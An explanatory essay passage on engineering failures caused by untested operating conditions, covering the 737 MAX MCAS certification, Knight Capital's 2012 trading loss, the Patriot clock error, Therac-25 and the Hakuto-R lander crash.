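Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" in the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres that airline flights seldom reach. The permitted probability of a hazardous failure was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its envelope, so the system could fail as often as once in ten thousand and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure exists to help engineers choose flight tests and is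 not a standard way to show that a system is safe. The accidents happened in the conditions for which Boeing had rated the failure "major".

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing checked its rating with pilots in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the force on the column increase. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to a false activation whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would later trigger MCAS.

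On the accident aircraft, the faulty sensor affected much more than the stabilizer. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong. These readings disagreed with the first officer's, and each disagreement triggered its own warning. The pilots in the simulator had to deal with only one problem, which had one obvious symptom.

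It can be sensible to test an effect without its cause, because a wiring fault, a broken motor and a software error can all move the stabilizer, and a single test can cover all of them. But this works only if the cause does nothing else that the pilots would notice. After the redesign of March 2016, Boeing had pilots repeat the assessment in a simulator, and they found no reason to change the rating. The NTSB concluded that neither the tests nor the written analysis had considered how a combination of alerts would affect a crew's choice of procedure.

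Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which became important only after MCAS was redesigned. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before they act, and manufacturers appear to have adopted this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The original version would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds, so a response later than four seconds would have made no difference. The new version ran for more than nine seconds, and a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face the full 2.5 degrees.

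The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of qualified airline pilots had measured much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, but a crew on a routine flight doesn't expect a fault.

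Two other tests were easier than real flight. To show that the MAX was safe when out of trim, Boeing used an error of 0.6 degrees, based on three seconds at the normal trim motor's rate of 0.2 degrees per second rather than MCAS's faster rate. In Boeing's engineering simulator, the hand-operated trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would have to overcome in the air.

### A ten-second response in 2012

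Boeing had some evidence against its assumption from the start. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator trials in which the stabilizer moved by itself during a wind-up turn. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, helped by what the engineer called teamwork. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. That pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether they should raise the rating to catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

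According to the House committee, six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds and that a reaction longer than ten seconds would be catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing could find no record of having shown any of them to the FAA. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they had not known about this finding.

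Michael Teal, the programme's former chief project engineer, played down its importance, saying he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. But that does not show how often pilots would intervene in time. If one pilot in a hundred were as slow as this one, a trial with two pilots would include a slow one only about 2% of the time. Two pilots are too few for a reliable estimate, and the wind-up turn is harsher than an ordinary climb. The result should still have prompted a larger trial, especially since these were Boeing's own test pilots and faced no misleading alerts.

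### Warnings inside Boeing

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether the system had some check, but MCAS went into service without one.

On 13 June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the engineer who had asked about the sensor recommended a further look. Two days later, another Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. On 20 June an engineer wrote that he did not think repeated activation was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

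Engineers discussed the false readings at a meeting on 22 June. According to the minutes, other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, MCAS was small in comparison, and Boeing did not need to redesign it. The engineers treated the stick shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS, and they seem not to have considered that it might stop a crew from noticing the stabilizer moving.

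In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA how it had analysed MCAS. It had identified false angle-of-attack data as a possible failure but had relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it. It had finished assessing single and multiple failures before changing MCAS, and had decided that the change did not require a new assessment. It had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that none of this had broken the FAA's rules.

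### Three flights with the same fault

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident. The flight recorder shows that the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker vibrated throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and this cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the cutout switches to disconnect the motor. He tried reconnecting it, but the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a light related to another system.

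On flight 610 the sensors disagreed by the same amount. The crew countered the first two activations with electric trim, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so this kept it from activating. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so they had no reason to know this, and they retracted the flaps again. Over the next six minutes MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation but did not fully reverse the last few.

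Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned pilots that a false angle reading could cause repeated nose-down movement, and instructed them to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The directive did not name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the function three days later.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. Again the stick shaker started and the readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS activated for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This disabled electric trim, so they had to keep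 pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft began its final dive.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor above right | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
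| Nose-down activations | Several | More than 20 | Four |
| Crew's response | Electric trim, then cutout and trimming by hand | Electric trim, not fully applied at the end | Electric trim, cutout, then apparently reconnected |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

### The aircraft, the crews and maintenance

Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS did not depend on a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the House committee that what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash had not alarmed him, since the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

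Some evidence supports this view. On the flight before the Lion Air 610 accident, a crew that had not heard of MCAS recovered by using the switches in an existing procedure. The Lion Air 610 crew had the same switches but did not use them. The Ethiopian crew apparently reconnected the trim motor, which went against the FAA's recent directive.

The argument is weaker when applied to the Ethiopian crew as a whole. They used the cutout switches early in a very short flight, but while the aircraft was still out of trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as speed and mistrim increase, and recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on restoring trim electrically first. So the pilots could carry out the step Boeing was counting on and still have an aircraft that was very hard to control. The House committee cites Indonesian investigators,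 who found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

Maintenance also played a part in the Lion Air accident. The aircraft took off with the same sensor fault that had disrupted its previous flight, and the House committee counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. According to newspaper coverage the committee cites, Indonesia's final report blamed the airline's maintenance and the pilots as well as Boeing's design and the FAA's certification. The MAX was also supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but this alert did not work on most MAX aircraft.

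These explanations are more compatible than the arguments after the crashes implied. As Dewar said of Ariane 5, correcting any link in the chain would have avoided the accident. Better maintenance or a faster crew response might have saved flight 610, but the design explains both accidents, which happened at two airlines with sensors that were wrong by very different amounts. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It also noted that experts generally want aircraft systems to limit the consequences of human error. Boeing had instead relied mainly on pilots responding correctly and promptly to a sensor fault.

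### How well the case fits the definition

The operating conditions that mattered combined a sensor stuck at a high reading, several alerts at once, repeated activation of the function, and a crew that expected none of it. Between 2012 and 2016, Boeing employees raised almost every part of this combination in writing. They asked about single sensor failures, false readings, repeated activation and slow pilot reactions, and they mentioned the stick shaker. But no test put these parts together.

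The requirement for real prior evidence is harder to satisfy. There was good evidence that MCAS did its intended job. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had no concerns about its normal operation at high speed, and the MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. The evidence that pilots could manage a false activation was much weaker. It came from simulator sessions with a simplified failure and from assumptions nobody had validated.

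It is also harder to show that the untested condition made the difference here than for Ariane 5. Flight 501's navigation units were bound to fail on its trajectory, whereas one of the three crews that faced the sensor fault survived. Without the extra alerts, pilots might have recognised the moving stabilizer sooner, but nobody can say how many would have, and the slow response in 2012 happened without those alerts.

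This case fits the pattern least well on whether the people responsible believed their evidence covered MCAS's operating conditions. Most of the engineers who replied to the warnings seem to have believed pilots would cope, and one wrongly believed MCAS would switch itself off. But Boeing had a documented catastrophic result in its files for six years before the first crash. Its internal requirements also prohibited MCAS from interfering with the pilots' control of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive, and it did both. Unlike Ariane 5's specification, Boeing's requirements covered the harm, at least in general terms, but nobody checked whether MCAS met them when a sensor failed. In that respect the crashes followed from a failure of verification, as the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter did.

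### The redesign and the proposed changes to certification

At a meeting in November 2018, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots that they were considering a version of MCAS that would activate only once. They expected to finish the fixes in perhaps six weeks. The Ethiopian crash came 15 weeks after the meeting. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, the last aviation authority to do so, and the aircraft was still out of service when the House committee reported in September 2020. By then Boeing was changing MCAS to use both sensors and had promised to describe the function in the pilots' manuals.

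With two sensors, one false reading would not necessarily trigger MCAS. Limiting MCAS to a single activation would reduce the damage if it did trigger, and describing it in the manual would help pilots recognise it. These changes address the failure that had already happened, but the recommendations to the FAA also covered failures in other systems and aircraft.

For the MAX and all other large American airliners, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for validated ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base its assumed pilot reaction times on scientific studies, account for the effect of surprise,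 and have test pilots wait that long before acting. It also recommended that the FAA assess any change to an existing aircraft by its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. Under the rule that applied to the MAX, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected.

The number of possible alert combinations is enormous, but a manufacturer does not have to list them all to test how alerts affect a crew. If Boeing's engineers had fed a false angle-of-attack reading into a simulator that modelled the rest of the cockpit, the fault itself would have triggered the stick shaker and the disagreement warnings in the right order, and no one would have had to predict their effect on the crew. MCAS would also have activated again after each correction, as long as the simulator ran the real control software. This is similar to the closed-loop test that the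 Ariane inquiry wanted. It would still have needed a simulator that modelled these effects of the fault correctly and ordinary airline pilots who did not know which fault was coming.

Most of these recommendations concern rules that Boeing had apparently followed. After the Lion Air crash, a review that the FAA never finalised found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the agency's regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulations were at fault. Hart wrote more cautiously that, as systems become more complex, complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety. When the NTSB made its recommendations in September 2019, manufacturers were still using the same process to certify other aircraft.

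## Knight Capital and old code switched on by an incomplete update

Both navigation units on Flight 501 ran the version of the program that the engineers had meant to install. A company that runs one program on many computers cannot assume that every machine has the intended version. It often updates the machines one after another while the business stays open, so for a time some run the new version and others the old. Which version runs on which machine is part of the system's configuration, and it is an operating condition just as a rocket's trajectory is. A program can work in one configuration and fail in another with no change to its code.

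*Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) cites figures in which configuration errors are the second-largest cause of disruption in one of Google's main services and a factor in 16% of production incidents at Facebook. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorts 772 real misconfigurations into four causes: settings that break a constraint, missing resources, errors in fitting components together, and misunderstandings of what a setting means.

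On 1 August 2012 the American broker and trading firm Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because a setting did different things on different servers. It switched on new code on seven of them, but on an eighth it switched on code that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, the web operations engineer John Allspaw warned engineers not to treat the order as a post-mortem. He argued that the SEC's job was to show which rules Knight had broken, so the order lists what people failed to do and rarely explains why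 their choices made sense to them. He also noted that electronic trading had no independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. The order is therefore a better guide to what the software did than to why people at Knight acted as they did.

### How the old code came to run

The program at fault, SMARS, was an automatic router. It took in customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought or sold the shares the customer wanted. One of its functions, Power Peg, went through four stages before it caused the loss:

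1. **2003:** Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where a flag could still activate it. A flag, as *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) explains, is a variable that turns a block of code on or off, much like a configuration option.
2. **2005:** Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each parent order and told it to stop when the order was complete. Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
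3. **July 2012:** The New York Stock Exchange was about to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a new trading scheme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code for it that would replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on.
4. **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and the group responsible for SMARS had no written procedure that required a check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures.

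All this did no harm until orders arrived with the flag set. Before then, the broken function was idle and the server with the old code handled its usual work.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares under the new scheme, and the order reaches SMARS with the flag set to "yes".

| | Server with the new code | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| The router reads the flag | The new code starts | Power Peg starts |
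| The router sends child orders | Exchanges fill them | Exchanges fill them |
| The customer's 1,000 shares are complete | The router stops | Power Peg sends more child orders |
| A minute later | Nothing more happens | Power Peg is still buying |

Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customer's order was complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Because the counter had been moved, Power Peg no longer compared the number of shares it had bought with the number the customer wanted, so it treated a finished order like a new one.

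Power Peg processed 212 customer orders in this way. In about 45 minutes, SMARS completed more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 for each customer order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would need to buy back.

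Trading on this scale moved prices against Knight. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012), a news report. According to The Trade, the exchange's owner reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight had to bear the cost of nearly all the rest. The loss works out to about $10 million per minute of the fault, and to 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. Some of the loss must have come later, when Knight closed those positions.

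Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, and Knight Capital (2012) later reported $461.1 million before tax. The firm did not go bankrupt, although some later accounts say it did. It raised $400 million by issuing new shares on 6 August, and in July 2013 it combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Forty-five minutes

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Some orders for the new scheme were meant for early trading, and these caused an internal system to send 97 e-mails to a group of staff between 8:01 and the opening. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

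The SEC considered the e-mails a missed opportunity. Allspaw answered that after any outage, investigators can find warnings that people overlooked, and asked whether the staff had seen such messages before and had any reason to trust them. The wording may not have helped, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled. The e-mails are weak evidence that anyone was careless, but they show that Knight's systems had registered the fault an hour and a half before it caused any losses.

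When trading began, the unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit. If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it ran late when trading was heavy. It raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior staff noticed the large positions at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account also held positions from other sources.

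Most of Knight's other checks examined orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were valid, so they passed these checks. Within SMARS, a price cap applied to some orders, but not to orders like these 212, which had arrived before the opening and were meant for the exchange's opening auction.

A character in *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a paper written as a classroom dialogue, exclaims that Knight took 45 minutes to turn off the malfunctioning server. The delay was partly because staff did not yet know that a single server was at fault. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. One group of traders at Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies when losses or profits passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar. At an SEC roundtable two months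 later, industry experts were receptive to automatic switches of this sort, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012).

The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so further orders activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. The SEC gave no figure for how much of the loss this caused.

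The removal was a rollback, which replaces a faulty new version with the previous one. Allspaw thought it was an unsurprising response so soon after an update, and he was right, because the previous version had run for years. But it had run under different conditions, without orders that carried the flag. Those orders were still arriving, so the rollback gave all eight servers the configuration that had failed on one.

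### The $7.5 million loss in October 2011

Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. It had run a weekend disaster recovery exercise with the data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using it to generate automatic price quotes.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. These changes were sensible, but Knight did not ask more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would prevent "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

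Allspaw regarded this criticism as hindsight, because almost any disaster has earlier incidents that look like warnings once the outcome is known. The October loss would not have led anyone to Power Peg, but the SEC's point does not depend on that. A limit that cut off any system after an abnormal run of orders might have reduced both losses, and Knight could have seen that it lacked such a limit without predicting either fault. Knight was also reviewing its trading controls at the time, as a new rule required. It mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

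### Deployment error or untested condition?

There is a good case for calling the loss simply a deployment error, meaning a mistake in putting software into use. The seven servers with the new code processed their orders correctly, so the eighth would presumably have done so too if the technician had copied the code to it. More tests of the new code would have found nothing, because it was not at fault. Knight blamed the installation of trading software in a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). In its press release, the SEC (2013) listed two critical missteps, the incorrect deployment and the 2005 change to the counter. Seven (2014), in *Knightmare*, presented the episode as a cautionary tale for DevOps, an approach that combines developing software with running it.

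The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Allspaw objected that review does not guarantee safety. No single check does, but an imperfect check can still be worth making. He also asked why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code, which the SEC did not explain. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions a deployment script that failed silently. This would explain the technician's confidence, but the claim needs better support because the SEC's order does not mention it.

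The missed copy left the old code on the eighth server, but the size of the loss depended on how that code responded to a signal meant for the new code, and nobody at Knight had tried that combination. If Knight had given the new code a new flag, the eighth server would most likely have ignored it, and some customers would have missed out on the new scheme for a morning. A character in *Miscomputation in software* suggests something similar, using a new kind of message instead of reusing the flag. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped after filling each order once.

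The mix of old and new code resulted from Knight's plan as well as from a slip. Knight installed the new code in stages, so for several days some servers were meant to run the new version and others the old. A staged release normally exposes faults while they are small, but this one exposed none, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the scheme opened on 1 August. By then every server was supposed to have the new code.

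Someone could have tested the mixture of old and new code with little effort by sending one flagged order to a test machine running the old code. To reveal the fault, the test would have had to be closed-loop, with a simulated exchange that filled the child orders and reported back. Without those reports, a stream of child orders could look like a router still trying to complete its task.

The case clearly meets two of the three tests for this class of failure. Knight had never run the router under this condition, and the seven working servers are clearer evidence than any from the 737 MAX that the router would have kept working without it. The third test, which requires real prior evidence, is harder to judge. SMARS had handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, with Power Peg idle inside it. But the SEC did not describe how Knight had tested the new code, and the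 evidence for Power Peg itself had been worthless since 2005. If one regards Power Peg as the component that failed, the case is closer to the units error on Mars Climate Orbiter, a defect that nobody had checked for.

Knight fits better than Boeing in terms of what the people responsible believed. No one at the firm realised that a server lacked the new code, and there is no sign that anyone had warned against running the two versions together.

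Other companies also have reused flags and leftover code. *Automatic Quality Assurance and Release (Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 18122)* (2018) proposed two checks that could detect an old flag being switched on: whether the code behind it has changed recently, and whether the system's measurements have left their recent range. Removing leftover code is still a problem, and *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an effort to automate the work at the delivery company DoorDash.

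### The penalty and the market access rule

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of what the fault cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Brokers had to comply by 14 July 2011, more than a year before the loss, though the SEC postponed some requirements to November 2011.

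As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule required such a broker to:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit;
- block erroneous orders, including any that appeared to be duplicates;
- review the effectiveness of its controls regularly, with a full review at least once a year;
- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls complied.

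Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC had explained its reasoning with a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that the controls had to be automatic, act before an order reached the market, and count orders sent as well as trades completed, and PMON met none of these requirements.

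A commenter on Allspaw's post, JC, argued that the SEC had prescribed exactly the controls needed to prevent such a disaster years in advance. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, because it left each firm to decide which limits were "appropriate". The rule was vague, but that made little difference to Knight, because the firm had already set a $2 million limit for the account where the shares accumulated and had not connected that limit to the router.

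## Failures caused by running time, removed safeguards, terrain and unusual inputs

Engineers working on Ariane 5, the 737 MAX and Knight's servers knew they had changed something, even if they misjudged the effects. A system can also leave its tested conditions without anyone regarding the event as a change, as when a crew leaves a machine on for four days or an analyst fills in a field that everyone before had left open. Such events seldom appear on a list of design changes, so they do not prompt the reviews and repeat tests that a new engine or program would.

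### A Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97, and no Patriot interceptors were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery, a radar and missile launchers under computer control, was guarding the air base. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) found that a timing error in the battery's computer had grown so large that the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

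The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour (2,400 km/h). They also expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour (6,000 km/h). The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

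Once the radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and processes signals only from that region, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counts time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer has to convert before using it in the prediction. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during arithmetic, are only 24 bits long.

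One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. GAO tabulated the resulting errors without giving the error for a single tick of the clock, but a short calculation reproduces them:

1. Assume that one of the 24 bits holds the sign and the other 23 hold the fraction. The computer can then store only multiples of 1/8,388,608.
2. The largest such multiple below one tenth is 838,860/8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.0000000954.
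3. In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
4. Multiplying the two gives an error of about 0.343 seconds.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A missile at 3,750 miles per hour covers about 575 metres in 0.343 seconds, so GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a somewhat faster Scud. Either distance is far too large for tracking. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of running.

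The shift grows with both the target's speed and the running time. Against an aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour, the same shift would have taken about 50 hours to build up, assuming a gate of the same size. A battery that ran for only a few hours could still track a Scud. The failure required both a fast target and a long run, and the two occurred together in the war.

The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials thought running a battery for that long was atypical, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although scaling up the Israeli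 figure would have given them 20 hours.

On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long that was. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have removed the danger.

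The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. The two accounts are compatible, since GAO attributed the delay to difficulty arranging wartime transport.

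The Army could easily have tested long running times at its software test facility in Huntsville, Alabama, where GAO's staff later intercepted simulated Scuds. A simulated attack after two days of continuous running would very probably have exposed the error, but the Army ran an endurance test only after the real attack.

The Patriot fits this class of failure only in part. Nobody had used it against Scuds before this war, so its record of success was short. By 21 February officials also knew that its accuracy fell with running time, but they wrongly believed that crews were restarting their batteries more often than they were.

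### Therac-25 and safety that depended on software

A safeguard can hide a fault, just as restarting a Patriot computer every few hours would have hidden its clock error. If a radiation machine has a mechanical switch that cuts the beam whenever its strength is wrong for the treatment, the software could order the wrong beam many times without harming a patient. Years of safe use would then be evidence about the software and the switch together, but would show little about the software alone. If the maker left out the switch in the next model, the same software would run outside its tested conditions.

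The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, had little besides software to protect patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Only 11 of the machines were in use, all in the US and Canada, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title. The machine could treat patients directly with a low-intensity electron beam or use a much more intense beam to produce X-rays, so it had to match the beam to the treatment every time.

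Feitelson's slides trace the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input, meaning that the result depended on which of two processes finished first. Such a fault may appear only when an operator types at a particular speed, so the machine can treat many patients correctly, and a tester who enters data at a steady pace may never see the fault.

*The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the case, says the first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. When problems began, people assumed the hardware was at fault and investigated only that. Ariane 5's engineers likewise treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise.

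Therac-25 could reasonably be left out of this section because coding errors played a part in its accidents. Leveson and Turner considered this unusual. In their view, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or the mishandling of environmental conditions. On that reading, Therac-25 resembles the units error on Mars Climate Orbiter, a defect that better checking of the code should have found. It is also hard to say how much evidence the manufacturer had that the software worked. Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about the software's development and quality control.

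Engineers would have needed luck or systematic variation of typing speeds to find the race condition itself. They could have shown the lack of protection more simply by making the software order the wrong beam on purpose, with no patient present, and checking whether anything else stopped it. They could have run this test without knowing of any particular bug, as long as they accepted that the software might have one.

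In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. If the same software error can affect both a machine and its backup, the two may fail from a common cause, as Ariane 5's two navigation units did.

### Hakuto-R and a crater rim

On 26 April 2023 a lunar lander belonging to the Japanese company ispace completed its braking sequence about 5 km above the surface, while its software put the altitude at zero. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than one metre per second. It sank slowly until it ran out of fuel and then, ispace believes, fell to the ground. The crash destroyed its cargo, which included a 10 kg rover from the United Arab Emirates, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error*.

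The mission, Hakuto-R, had gone well until then. The lander had survived the launch and a long cruise through space, and it had changed orbit several times as planned. According to ispace (2023), when the lander passed over the rim of a crater during its descent, the ground dropped away by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. The gap between this measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than the software allowed for, so it treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

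Mehta noted in *Moon Monday #129* that the sensor's reading was correct. ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The filter makes sense over level ground, where a sudden jump of 3 km almost certainly means a broken sensor, but a working sensor should measure the same jump over a crater rim.

Once the software had rejected correct readings, the rule also gave it no good way to correct its estimate, so later correct readings would have looked wrong too. This may be why the final error was about 5 km, more than the height of the cliff, though ispace did not explain the difference.

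The lander's software was not written for this route because ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review, a formal check of the finished design, which ended in February 2021. The new site, which the company found more interesting, was inside Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles (80 km) wide, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. ispace said it took the change into account in its overall analysis and ran numerous landing simulations, but it later found that these had not adequately included the terrain along the lander's path.

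No independent body investigated the crash, as far as the public record shows, so the account rests mainly on the company's own analysis. That analysis is still fairly persuasive because it draws on flight data and attributes the crash to the company's own planning, and because Mehta called the accompanying briefing unusually candid.

ispace could have run this test with the landing simulation it already had, and maps clearly show the rim of the 80 km crater. If the simulation had included the rim, the simulated altitude would have jumped, the filter would have cut off the sensor, and the simulated lander would have stopped high above the ground.

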